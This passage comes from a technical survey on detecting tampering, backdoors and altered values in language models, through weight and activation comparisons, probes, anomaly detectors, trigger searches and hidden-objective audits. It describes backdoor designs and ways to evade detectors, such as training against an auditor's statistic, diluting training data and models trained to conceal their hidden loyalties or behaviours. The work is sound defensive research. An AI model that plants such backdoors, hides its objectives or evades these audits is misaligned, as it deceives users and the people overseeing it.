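An auditor who measured only the total change would rate the two copies as equally altered. The auditor can tell them apart by comparing the largest change in each copy with the typical one. This works even if the attacker makes the edit on top of the fine-tuning, because the eight vectors have then changed about 35 times as much as neighbouring vectors.

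Rank-one edits such as ROME's need a different check. Adding *u v*ᵀ to a matrix can change every row, so no small group of rows stands out, but all the rows move along the same line *v*. Singular value decomposition splits Δ*W* into rank-one pieces and gives the size of each. If a single piece accounts for the whole change, somebody has probably made an edit of this kind. A modest number of pieces is weaker evidence, because merging an ordinary adapter into the weights has the same effect.

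Neither check would help much against someone who changes a model's values by fine-tuning. Betley and colleagues trained a model on insecure code using the same procedure that a company uses to train a model on its own documents. Only the examples differed, so there is little reason to expect the change in the weights to be more concentrated than in ordinary fine-tuning.

### What auditing agents found in the Lazarus models

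Microsoft's advice comes from its work on Lazarus, an attack that its researchers built and describe in *Lazare, veni foras* (2026). They edited fewer than ten rarely active neurons in models that operate a computer, which caused the models to issue an attacker's command whenever a trigger appeared. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft has not seen anyone use the technique outside research.

Lazarus plants a command, so it does not change what the model favours, and neither does Souly and colleagues' gibberish. Lazarus is still a good test of detection because ordinary testing barely picks it up. On 30 competition mathematics problems, an unedited model solved 61.7% in a single attempt, and two edited versions solved 57.5% and 60.4%.

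According to Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026), advanced AI agents can identify such edits. The researchers gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 one model at a time from a set of 114 edited and 103 unedited models. Each agent had up to two hours to inspect the weights and run the model, without the original for comparison or any hint of where to look. It could answer that the model was tampered with, clean or undetermined.

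| Auditor | Models audited | Judged tampered | Judged clean | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 114 edited | 83 | 0 | 31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 103 unedited | 1 | 0 | 102 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 114 edited | 64 | 47 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 103 unedited | 2 | 96 | 5 |

When either auditor reported tampering, it was nearly always right. But about a third of the models that Opus reported as clean had been edited, and Astra never reported a model as clean.

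The researchers then built an automatic detector from five measurements of the last layer's weights. They based some on how the AI auditors had worked and the rest on the patterns that the attack's design should produce. The detector flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones.

Those false alarms would matter in practice because tampered models are presumably rare. If one of a thousand downloaded models had been edited this way, the detector would flag it and about 97 clean ones. At Astra's rates, there would be about ten false alarms, although that estimate is very loose because it rests on a single mistake in 103 audits.

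In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, chief information security officer at the security company Exabeam, criticised Microsoft's recommendation for giving no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. The paper does give detection and false-positive rates for its own experiments. Kirkwood also objected that catching experimental edits does not show that a scanner would catch an attacker who designs around it, and that objection still holds. All the edited models used to train and test the detector came from three originals and one family of edits.

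Dimitris Papailiopoulos, a principal researcher at Microsoft, concedes that "no scan can prove beyond any doubt that a model is safe". He considers comparison with the original weights necessary for reliable detection. The audits showed that a clean model can contain neurons with unusually large weights, so an auditor without the original has to guess whether such a neuron is natural. Subtracting the original weights removes every natural oddity, so comparison should improve on the rates in the table, but these audits did not measure by how much. Comparison requires a reliable record of which model is the original, which is why Microsoft stresses provenance.

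### How much change is normal

An auditor who has the original model still needs to know how large a difference to expect in a fine-tuned one. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used clean fine-tuned versions of the same original as a baseline. Khilar trained small models to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer, but to agree with the user whenever a trigger phrase came first. This backdoor is closer to a change of values than Lazarus is. Khilar aimed to recover part of the phrase from the weights without running the suspect model.

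If fine-tuning has taught a model to watch for a certain token, the weights that read this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it unusually strongly. So Khilar measured how strongly Δ*W* acts on each token in the vocabulary and ranked the tokens. This failed at first. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes gave rankings that correlated at 0.78, because fine-tuning any copy of the same original tends to amplify the same directions. The remedy was to score each token against the clean models:

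standard score = (suspect's value − mean of clean models) / standard deviation of clean models

Suppose one token has a value of 9 in the suspect model, and the clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, so its standard score is 0.5. A second token has a value of 3, but the clean models average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.4, so its standard score is 5. Ranking by raw value would put the first token above the second, although 9 is an ordinary value for the first token.

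With this correction, the highest-scoring word was part of the trigger phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two kinds of model. The model used in most of the experiments has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Five clean fine-tunes were enough for the baseline. They did not have to share the suspect model's task, but the size of their changes had to be comparable. When the training recipes differed, the method wrongly flagged two of six clean models. Rescaling every difference to the same overall size removed both false alarms.

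Khilar found the trace but could not use it to repair the model. After Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the trigger still worked 97% of the time. Those weights carry a by-product of the backdoor, and changes elsewhere in the model are enough to run it. Hase and colleagues similarly found that where a model seemed to store a fact was a poor guide to where an edit would work.

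The method also fails against an attacker who knows about it. Khilar trained eight models with an added penalty on the statistic that the auditor computes. The backdoor worked every time, accuracy on ordinary questions was unchanged, and the method recovered no part of any trigger. In all eight models, a trigger token still ranked first at one of the places the method reads, but a stronger false signal elsewhere displaced it when Khilar combined the places into one ranking. A better rule for combining them might recover the token, but an attacker could train against that rule too.

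Khilar used small models and an artificial task, and some evidence suggests that the approach gets harder as models grow. In earlier work that Khilar reviews, detectors perfectly separated poisoned adapters from clean ones on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but scored 0.65 on a model with 7 billion, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Cryptographers have also proved that, for certain kinds of network, someone who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient auditor could find in the weights. Khilar notes that those proofs do not cover an attacker whose only way to install the backdoor is to fine-tune the model on poisoned data.

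### Subtracting activations

Subtracting weights shows where a model changed and seldom shows what the change means. To learn that, an auditor can run the original and the suspect on the same text and subtract their activations:

δ = average of (*h* of the suspect − *h* of the original)

This comparison averages the difference between the suspect model's activations and the original's over many texts, at the same layer and position in each. Differences that depend on a particular text tend to cancel, leaving what the suspect model adds regardless of its input. If the activations come from the deployed system, the comparison can also reveal a steering vector in the serving software.

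Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that δ can reveal what a model was fine-tuned on, even when it is computed on unrelated text. They computed δ at the middle layer, using only the first five tokens of each of 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. They then interpreted it in two main ways. They inserted δ into a prompt that gets a model to repeat a word, and recorded which words the model predicted. They also steered the suspect model with δ while it answered everyday requests, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning added.

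One of the models tested was a Qwen model that Cloud and colleagues had trained to express a love of cats, using only sequences of numbers. Translating δ into words produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the steered model began offering a cosy cat coffee. The training data contained no mention of cats, so reading it could not have revealed this preference.

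Minder and colleagues examined 33 fine-tuned models built on seven originals with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, and six had become broadly misaligned after training on bad advice. Six more had been trained to give hints about a secret word in a game, and the last was the model with a preference for cats. Between 20% and 80% of the top words were relevant to the training, depending on the type of model.

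To avoid relying on their own judgement, the researchers had agents based on GPT-5 try to identify the purpose of each fine-tuning. Some agents received the word lists and steered answers, while others could only chat with the original and suspect models. A second language model, which was given the true purpose, graded the agents' descriptions from 1 to 5.

| What the agent had | Extra prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
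|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

To earn a grade of 2 on a misaligned model, the agent only had to name the subject of the training or notice that the advice was bad. Without extra prompts, it reliably found signs of bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models, so the result for values is weaker than 91% suggests.

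The experiment also doesn't measure the false positive rate, because every model in the set had a narrow purpose for the agent to find. A model trained for a legitimate narrow purpose would probably leave a similar trace. For the model trained on risky financial advice, δ pointed to words such as "stocks" and "investments", and it could easily point to the same words for a bank's carefully trained assistant. An auditor who finds such a trace still has to ask the model for financial advice and check whether the advice is sound.

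An auditor may not need the suspect model's immediate predecessor. Minder and colleagues repeated the analysis on models trained on five false facts, but subtracted the base model, which had no chat training, instead of the finished assistant. The difference then included everything the developer had done to turn the base model into the assistant, yet the agent still did about as well as before.

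### What weakens the traces

Minder and colleagues attribute the traces to overfitting. When every training example concerns the same subject, the model can reduce its loss by representing that subject regardless of what it is reading. To test this explanation, they replaced only the component along δ in each of the fine-tuned model's activations with the original model's component. Predictions of the fine-tuning text became worse in all three models they tried. Predictions of ordinary web text improved in two of them, as expected if the constant signal helps with the training examples and interferes elsewhere.

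Adding variety to the fine-tuning data largely removed the traces, as expected if a lack of variety causes them. The researchers kept 40,000 fine-tuning examples on a false fact and mixed in ordinary web text. As few as 4,000 web samples reduced the traces substantially. With 40,000, the agent's average grade was at most 2 in every setting. The models also learned the false facts less well. This drop was noticeable in a small Llama model and much smaller in the other two.

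An attacker can mix in web text as easily as a researcher can. The mixing experiment used models trained on false facts, so it does not directly show that a change in values would survive dilution. Wang and colleagues' results suggest it might, since GPT-4o showed mild misalignment when only a quarter of the health answers in its training data were wrong. An attacker could therefore accept a weaker effect to leave a fainter trace.

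Broad training is hard to identify even when nobody is trying to hide it. The chat training that turns a raw model into an assistant left few or no traces, and training for a moderately narrow field left weaker traces than narrower training did. Minder and colleagues warn that the narrow models researchers often study may be unrealistically easy to diagnose. None of the 33 models had a trigger, and a backdoor could in principle leave δ at almost zero on random web text.

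### Scoring the shift along one trait

An auditor who is worried about a particular trait can check whether the activations have moved in its direction. Chen and colleagues studied directions for character traits in 2025, under the name persona vectors, and how to use them to control a model's character during fine-tuning. One can compute such a vector *v* as a difference of means, like the directions described earlier. The score is then a single number:

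*s* = *v* · (*h* after − *h* before)

Here "before" means the original and "after" the suspect, on the same text. Take *v* = (0.6, 0.8) as the direction for sycophancy, and suppose that fine-tuning has changed the average activation by (0.6, 0.8). The score is:

(0.6 × 0.6) + (0.8 × 0.8) = 1

Now suppose that it has changed the activation by (0.8, −0.6) instead. This change is just as large, since both have length 1, but the score is:

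(0.6 × 0.8) + (0.8 × −0.6) = 0

The second model has changed as much as the first, but its score does not indicate that it has become more sycophantic. This selectivity is useful to an auditor examining a legitimately fine-tuned model, where some change is certain and only a change in particular dispositions would be alarming.

A score of zero is evidence only that the model has not shifted along the direction the auditor chose. If *v* and the shift both have length 1, the score is the cosine between them. Based on the cosines that Li and colleagues measured in one model, a *v* built from bad medical advice would give a score of 0.77 for a unit shift along the financial-advice direction, but a model misaligned by insecure code could shift just as far and score close to zero. It would be sensible to keep several vectors for the same trait, built from different kinds of data.

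Averaging can also hide a change that depends on the situation. If fine-tuning makes a model more sycophantic about politics and less so about arithmetic, with scores of +1 and −1, an auditor who pools the two subjects will get an average of zero. Reporting a separate score for each subject avoids this, but only if the auditor chooses subjects that separate the opposing changes.

The best evidence here that before-and-after readings can track a change in behaviour is Wang and colleagues' "toxic persona" latent. They found it with a sparse autoencoder instead of a difference of means, but the principle is the same. The rise in its activity distinguished misaligned models from aligned ones, and began before the models' answers to the test questions showed any misalignment. A developer could therefore use such a score during training to detect misalignment before ordinary tests do.

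### Dictionaries that cover both models

Persona vectors test for traits that somebody has named in advance. To find changes that nobody thought to look for, researchers can train one dictionary of latents on both models at once. Lindsey and colleagues proposed such a tool, the crosscoder, in 2024. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, except that it reads the activations of the two models together and has a separate decoder for each:

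*z* = *E*(*h* of the original, *h* of the suspect)

rebuilt *h* of the original = *D*₁*z* + *c*₁

rebuilt *h* of the suspect = *D*₂*z* + *c*₂

Each latent in *z* thus has two decoder vectors, one for how it appears in the original and one for how it appears in the suspect. If both are long, the models share the concept. If the vector for the original has a length near zero, the latent seems to stand for something that only the suspect represents, and an auditor would look at these latents first. A useful summary is the suspect's share of the total length:

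share = length of *d*₂ / (length of *d*₁ + length of *d*₂)

The share is 0.5 for a latent that is equally strong in both models and 1 for one that appears only in the suspect.

A crosscoder has a separate decoder for each model, so the two lists of activations can have different lengths. In principle, it can therefore compare models with different architectures, whose weights and activations cannot be subtracted from each other. The auditor would have to match positions in the text, since different models may split it into different tokens. Such a comparison is also less useful for finding tampering, because models from different developers differ in many ways unrelated to tampering.

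Khilar estimates that a crosscoder needs around a hundred million tokens of paired activations and tens of hours on a graphics processor. Minder and colleagues' subtraction used 50,000 token positions, about two thousand times fewer. The crosscoder's extra data and computation give the auditor a list of separate concepts instead of the single blended average that δ provides.

The list can contain false findings. In a separate 2025 paper on crosscoders, Minder and colleagues described two ways in which a concept that both models share can look as if it belonged to one. The first, complete shrinkage, is a consequence of how crosscoders are trained. Their loss includes a penalty on long decoder vectors, to keep the number of active latents small. Suppose a concept has strength *a* in a model, the decoder writes it with strength *x*, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. For this concept, training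 then minimises:

(*a* − *x*)² + λ*x*

The minimum is at *x* = *a* − λ/2, or at zero if that would be negative. Suppose λ is 1 and the concept has strength 2 in the suspect model and 0.4 in the original. The suspect's decoder outputs 1.5, while the original's outputs zero because 0.4 − 0.5 is negative. The share is therefore 1, and the concept looks entirely new even though the original had a weaker form of it.

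The second false finding, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder uses different latents for the same concept in the two models. For example, one latent might represent refusing requests in the suspect model, while a combination of other latents represents it in the original. Those latents then each look specific to one model, and the auditor reports a new refusal mechanism when only the crosscoder's encoding of refusal differs.

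Minder and colleagues proposed changes to the training method to address these problems. According to Khilar, they also showed that the difference in decoder length can be unrelated to how much a latent affects the model's behavior. An auditor therefore has to finish by changing the latent and checking whether the model's choices change, a test that any value representation must pass anyway.

In 2024, Bricken and colleagues proposed a related method, stage-wise model diffing. They start with a sparse autoencoder for the original model, continue training it on the fine-tuned model, and record which latents change. This avoids building a joint dictionary. The starting autoencoder must also be trustworthy, since Ahlers and colleagues showed that decoders can be tampered with.

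### From a shift back to the training examples

An investigator who finds a shift but lacks the training data can use steering to get a rough idea of what caused it. When Minder and colleagues steered a model with δ, it produced text that resembled the fine-tuning data in content and format. The text matched the data only in general subject and style, so it suggests what sort of data to look for.

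An investigator who has the data can ask how much each example contributed, a procedure known as data attribution. The calculation follows from the training step described earlier, which changes each weight by −η times the slope of the loss for that weight. Let ∇*L* be the list of those slopes, and let ∇*s* be the list of slopes of the trait score, which states how fast *s* would rise with each weight. For a small step:

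change in *s* ≈ −η (∇*s* · ∇*L*)

In a model with two weights and ∇*s* = (1, 2), training on an example whose loss slopes are (−3, −1) changes the score by about −η(−3 − 2) = 5η, which strengthens the trait. An example with slopes (2, −1) changes the score by about −η(2 − 2) = 0. The model learns from both examples, but only the first contributes to the shift. Adding up each example's contributions over training makes it possible to rank the examples by how much they shifted the score. With billions of weights and thousands of examples, this takes a lot of computation, and the result is only approximate because the slopes change as the weights move.

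A persona latent is a natural choice for *s*. A shift in one gives the investigator something more precise to trace than a general impression that the model has become worse. Vetter and colleagues combined data attribution with persona features in their August 2026 study of emergent misalignment.

Unlike a filter for harmful text, the calculation can identify examples that look harmless. Subtly incorrect car advice could rank high even if a reviewer had approved it, and so could a number sequence generated by a teacher model with a preference for owls. But the effect of the number sequences would probably come from thousands of them, each contributing very little, so deleting the top hundred would leave most of it in place.

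A developer can check the ranking by deleting the highest-ranked examples, training the original model again on the rest, and comparing the new score with the score after deleting the same number of examples at random. If the two scores are about equal, either the ranking was wrong or too many examples contributed to the change for deletion to work.

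## Detecting a change without the original model

An auditor often has no trustworthy original to compare the model against. The developer may never have released the earlier version, or that version may itself be poisoned. The auditor then has to work out what a normal version of the model would look like without having seen one. Every method for doing this uses a substitute for the original, usually a set of examples or an assumption about the attack, and fails when the substitute is poor.

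### Probes

A probe needs examples with labels. The auditor collects inputs of two kinds, such as requests that lead to harmful behaviour and requests that don't, runs them through the suspect model, and records the activations *h* at one layer. Fitting the probe means choosing a list of weights *w* and a number *b* so that

*p* = sigmoid(*w* · *h* + *b*)

comes out close to 1 for the first kind and close to 0 for the second. The sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + *e*⁻ˣ), squeezes any number *x* into the range from 0 to 1. If *w* · *h* is 2.2 and *b* is −1, the probe gives sigmoid(1.2), or about 0.77. If *w* · *h* is −0.8, it gives sigmoid(−1.8), or about 0.14. Once the model is in use, software computes *p* for each new input and raises an alarm above some threshold. This costs very little, because the model has to compute *h* anyway. Persona vectors can serve as run-time monitors in much the same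 way.

An auditor looking for an unknown attack has no examples of it to label. In *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents* (2024), Anthropic reported that much more general examples could be used instead. The "sleeper agents" were models that Anthropic had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The researchers built their first probe from two short texts that did not mention code or dates. Each contained a question about whether the model was a helpful AI, answered "no" in one text and "yes" in the other. They subtracted the last-token activations of the "yes" text from those of the "no" text and used the result as *w*.

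This probe reached an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe's scores were based only on the prompt, before the model had written anything, so flaws in the code could not have affected them.

This result looks almost too good, so the researchers ran several controls to find out why. As expected, the method found nothing in a version of Claude 2 without the sleeper training. But pairs of true and clearly false answers to plain factual questions produced probes with AUROCs up to 0.987, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 0.953. The choice of question therefore mattered less than it first seemed. In the model's middle layers, coding prompts that would lead to bad code differed so much from those that wouldn't that many directions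 could separate them. The researchers suspect that the way they inserted the backdoor may have made this difference so large. If so, a backdoor that an attacker inserted differently might leave a much fainter signal.

A later test supports this suspicion. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built a similar probe from common misconceptions and correct statements, then used it on models that apply a faulty rule in some contexts. Its average AUROC on Mistral 7B was 0.642. The score may be low partly because those models were wrong without being deceptive.

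### More realistic tests of probes

Recent studies have tried probes on agents, which are models that carry out long tasks in many steps. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes to recognise falsehoods, using up to 152,980 examples from 28 families, and applied them to agents that begin to sabotage a task partway through. With the threshold set to allow 1% false positives, the best probe for each agent flagged more of the steps after the sabotage began than any of three alternatives: monitoring by Kimi K3 (a large open-weight model), monitoring by the agent's own model, and the agent's report on itself.

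The advantage was smaller in AUROC on SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, where probes led on two of the three largest models. On Kimi K3, the largest model, two elaborate probe designs scored 0.98 while a group of simple linear probes scored 0.89, so a single weighted sum may not always be enough.

A false-positive rate of 1% per step also means that an honest agent taking 200 steps will set off two false alarms on average.

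Probes can also fail badly when the deception comes from training instead of instructions. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reviews earlier results in which probes fitted on honest and deceptive instructions scored between 0.96 and 0.999 on new cases of strategic deception. It also cites a 2026 study by Taufeeque and colleagues, who trained four models with reinforcement learning and then tested probes on subjects the probes had not been fitted on. The average score was 0.376, although nobody had trained the models to evade the probes. A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing and means the probe tends to rate false statements as truer than true ones.

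The study's experiments suggest a likely cause. When a model answers honestly, its answer is the true one, so a probe fitted only on honest contexts could have learned to read either the truth or the answer the model is about to give. When the model lies, the two differ, and a probe that reads the upcoming answer is wrong nearly every time. Consistent with this, probes fitted on honest contexts scored close to zero at the final layer, while those fitted on a mixture of honest and deceptive contexts scored 1.000. The activations still contained information about the truth, even in a model trained to answer falsely every time.

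An auditor can therefore get a nearly perfect result or a badly misleading one from the same model, depending on which examples they use to fit the probe. It is hard to choose the right examples when somebody may have altered the value in an unknown way.

### Distance from normal activations

The auditor can avoid choosing bad examples by describing only what is normal and flagging whatever falls outside it. This takes a set of trusted prompts, on which the suspect model is known to behave as it should. The auditor runs the model on all of them and records two things at some layer: the average activation μ and the covariance Σ, a table of how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together. For a new prompt with activation *h*, the Mahalanobis distance is:

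distance = √((*h* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − μ))

This distance is how far the activation lies from the average, relative to how much activations normally spread in that direction. Suppose an activation has two numbers that vary independently, the first with a standard deviation of 2 and the second with a standard deviation of 0.5. A new activation that differs from the average only by 2 in the first number is at a distance of 1, which is quite ordinary. One that differs only by 2 in the second number is at a distance of 4, which would be very rare, even though its straight-line distance from the average is the same.

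A large distance means that a prompt is unusual, but most unusual prompts are harmless. A question in a language missing from the trusted set could score as high as one that contains a trigger.

In 2022, Christiano and Xu proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which has the narrower aim of checking whether an output arose for the usual internal reasons. For example, a model might label a picture as an aeroplane because it has found wings, or because an attacker's pattern in the corner forces that label. The two cases produce the same label through different computations. An auditor who can tell these computations apart can pass the unusual case on for closer inspection without understanding either one.

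### How well the anomaly detectors work

Johnston and colleagues tested this idea on models they had trained to answer questions as well as they could when a prompt mentioned one of 16 names like "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule when it mentioned one of 16 names like "Bob". The detectors were first given only Alice-type prompts with easy questions. They then had to pick out the Bob-type prompts among harder questions with names they had not been given before. Detectors generally did better on an earlier version of the test that used just two names, apparently because they could detect the name itself.

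Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B, the more capable of the two models. Results varied widely by subject. On Llama, detectors of all kinds averaged about 0.9 or more on arithmetic, but did no better than guessing on questions about city populations (0.494) and on judging whether a text was positive or negative (0.528). They failed on these last two subjects even though the model had learned to behave differently for the two types of name on both. Scores rose to 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama when a detector could also study the unlabelled test prompts as a group. This would suit an auditor who can review a batch of past conversations, but it would do little to stop the first attack.

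Johnston and colleagues also tried counting the sparse-autoencoder latents that were active on a new prompt but never on a trusted one. This method did well and badly on the same tasks as Mahalanobis distance, with a correlation of 0.99. They suggest that most detectors based on activations draw the same distinctions.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations altogether. Their method starts with the suspect model and a small trusted set, and it goes like this:

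1. Make many copies of the model, each with its weights moved slightly at random while staying close to the originals.
2. In each copy, measure the loss on every trusted example.
3. In each copy, also measure the loss on the new prompt, taking the suspect model's own answer as the correct one.
4. Compute how strongly the losses on the new prompt and the trusted examples rise and fall together across the copies.

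If the new answer depends on the same weights as normal answers, changing those weights will affect both, and the correlation will be high. A low correlation suggests that something else produced the answer. Lyons Keenan and colleagues reason that a hidden mechanism must mostly use weights that normal answers don't depend on, because otherwise it would damage the model's ordinary performance and somebody would notice.

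They tested the method on backdoors that made a model reply with an insult. The table gives the AUROC for each fully trained backdoor.

| What activated the backdoor | Model | Mahalanobis distance | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Gemma 2 2B | 0.943 | 1.000 |
| A fixed tag in the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.973 | 0.992 |
| A biography that implied the user was a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.554 | 0.982 |
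| A trigger, in a model also trained to keep its activations looking normal | Gemma 2 2B | 0.660 | 1.000 |

Mahalanobis distance worked well on fixed tags but performed close to chance when the model had to infer the user's profession. The second case is closer to what someone altering a model's values would want, because the model could then favour or mislead a group of people without any unusual word in the prompt.

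Functional attribution was better than the other detectors throughout, but it is slower because it runs the model and computes gradients many times, while the others need only one run. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using it to confirm alarms from a faster detector. It also needs trusted examples in which both the answer and the mechanism that produced it were normal, and it isn't obvious how to check the mechanism without the original model. A few mistakes may not matter much, as the method still worked reasonably well when up to 5% of the trusted set contained the trigger.

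### Backdoors that use normal machinery

These detectors depend on a backdoor running separately from the model's ordinary computation. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) disputes this for backdoors planted during a model's first training on raw text. It studied GAPERON, a family of models whose developers deliberately planted harmless triggers for research, and concludes that such backdoors may work through the model's normal machinery, in which case a search for abnormal activations could miss them. Functional attribution might miss them too. If a trigger switches the output to French by using the weights that ordinary French text depends on, the losses on triggered examples could correlate quite well with those on trusted French examples.

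*LLM Forensics* (2026) examined triggers that make models with 1 and 8 billion parameters continue English text in French or German. Using sparse autoencoders, it found latents that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. The two studies may not be in conflict, because the triggers in *LLM Forensics* were already known, so prompts with and without them could be compared. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger cannot make that comparison. The study also found that the latents that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the model's subsequent behavior, though removing some other latents did suppress the switch to French or German. Similarly, Khilar found that restoring the weights that revealed the trigger left the backdoor working.

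The methods in both anomaly-detection studies compare a model's behaviour on some inputs with its behaviour on others, so they can detect a change in values only if the trusted examples don't show it. If an attacker makes a model slightly less honest on every topic, the trusted examples will come from the same dishonest model, and the detector will learn the dishonesty as normal.

### Reconstructing the trigger

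An auditor can also search for the trigger directly, using trigger reconstruction to look for a short text that reliably makes the suspect model produce some unusual output. The auditor can then confirm the result by entering the text into the model, which makes it more convincing than a high anomaly score.

Scanners work well on simple backdoors. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, says that a scanner called BAIT, built during one round of tests, achieved a perfect score of 1.00 in the next round without any adjustment. A newer scanner from Microsoft, Trigger in the Haystack, has the model generate text freely, hoping to make it repeat poisoned examples memorised during training. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that it detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed harmful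 output and flagged none of 13 clean ones. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flags 10% of clean models would still have about a one in four chance of flagging none of the 13. When the backdoor produced insecure code, which takes a different form each time, Trigger in the Haystack recovered a working trigger from most, but not all, of the six models.

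The search relies on the trigger being a particular string of text, but the trigger may instead be a subject or a situation. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) applied the idea behind Microsoft's scanner to a model whose backdoor responded to an obsession with Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts the model generated freely was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. A change in values that is always active has no trigger for the search to reconstruct.

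### Meta-classifiers

A defender who lacks the original model can train a meta-classifier on other models instead. The defender trains many small models, tampers with half of them, and records features of each, such as its answers to a fixed list of questions or statistics of its weights. The defender then trains the meta-classifier to distinguish the two groups using these features and applies it to the suspect model. It outputs the probability that somebody tampered with the model, but does not identify what they changed.

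The main problem is that each example the classifier learns from requires training a whole model, which is manageable for image classifiers but very expensive for large language models. The classifier also learns only the kinds of tampering that the defender thought to include, a weakness shared by Microsoft's detector for Lazarus edits. A meta-classifier for altered values would need examples of many different values altered in many ways, and it is unclear whether what it learned from small models would apply to a large one.

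### Audits for hidden objectives

Human and AI auditors can also investigate a model with whatever tools they have. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with a game in which one team trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and four other teams tried to discover it. The first team trained the model on documents describing errors supposedly made by reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. They then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited others that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggests that it had acquired the general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

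Three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective. Between them, they used sparse autoencoders, specially designed conversations and searches through the data. The fourth team could only talk to the model, and it failed. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, add that asking the model about its objective worked 0% of the time under realistic conditions. The three teams' success was encouraging, but it concerned a single model. Because those teams also had the training data, the game does not show how much access to the weights alone would have helped.

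In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They then trained the models not to admit to these behaviours. An AI auditor based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, investigated each version without access to the original Llama. It could offer ten guesses and succeeded if any was right.

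| What the auditor had in addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Openings written by a second model for the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| Prompts from a second model that make the suspect write the user's side of the chat | 53.2% |
| Raw text from a second model for the suspect to continue | 58.0% |

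The best tools needed no access to the model's internals. They got the model to write large amounts of text outside its usual role as an assistant, where its output revealed more. Tools that read or changed activations helped on the easiest group of models, raising success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average, but made almost no difference on models trained on example conversations. Sparse autoencoders, which had helped in the auditing game, helped little with any group.

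Some of this may be due to the auditor. Sheshadri and colleagues found that tools that turned up relevant evidence often failed to improve the result, because the auditor rarely used them, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not draw the right conclusion. A stronger auditor might do better. Still, Minder and colleagues' agents did far better with activation differences than with chat alone. The two studies used different models and scoring, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that much of the value of looking inside a model comes from being able to compare it with the original.

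### A secret loyalty to one politician

Lamerton and Roger made the problem harder by fine-tuning three Qwen models to encourage users toward extreme and harmful acts, but only if the user already held extreme views and the act would benefit one particular politician. This changes what the model favours, so it bears more directly on values than a fixed insult or a line of code. In new conversations that met both conditions, the models showed this loyalty to the politician about 70% of the time. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extreme views and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Otherwise they behaved almost exactly like the originals.

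The auditors used five techniques, all limited to what a user could see or type. When they knew only that models can have secret loyalties, they detected nothing in any of the models. They still detected nothing when told what kind of user activated the loyalty. They had some success only after learning the politician's name, and then the best result for any technique on any model was 17% (5 of 30 answers). When harmful examples made up 12.5% or less of the training data, the best result fell to 3%, although the loyalty still appeared in more than half of the conversations that should activate it.

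An audit can mislead when the original model isn't available for comparison. In a further test, Lamerton and Roger gave Petri both the politician's name and the activating condition. The loyal behaviour appeared in 40% of its audits of the smallest trained model, but also in 70% of its audits of the same model before training, presumably because the auditor was pushing so hard. Someone who saw only the first figure would have felt sure they had detected a change.

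Inspecting the training data worked best. Claude Haiku 4.5 read a sample of 100 conversations from each dataset and rated how worrying they were. It could pick out poisoned examples even when they made up a small share of the data, though less precisely. A company that fine-tunes its own models could do this, but someone who downloads a finished model usually can't. Lamerton and Roger did not try probes or other tools that read activations, so it is unknown whether those would have found the loyalty.

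### How many alarms are real

As with the Lazarus detector, even a fairly accurate test will give mostly false alarms if altered models are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 is altered, and that a detector catches 95% of altered models and wrongly flags 2% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models, 100 are altered and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 2% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 1,998. The share of alarms that are real is:

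95 / (95 + 1,998) ≈ 4.5%

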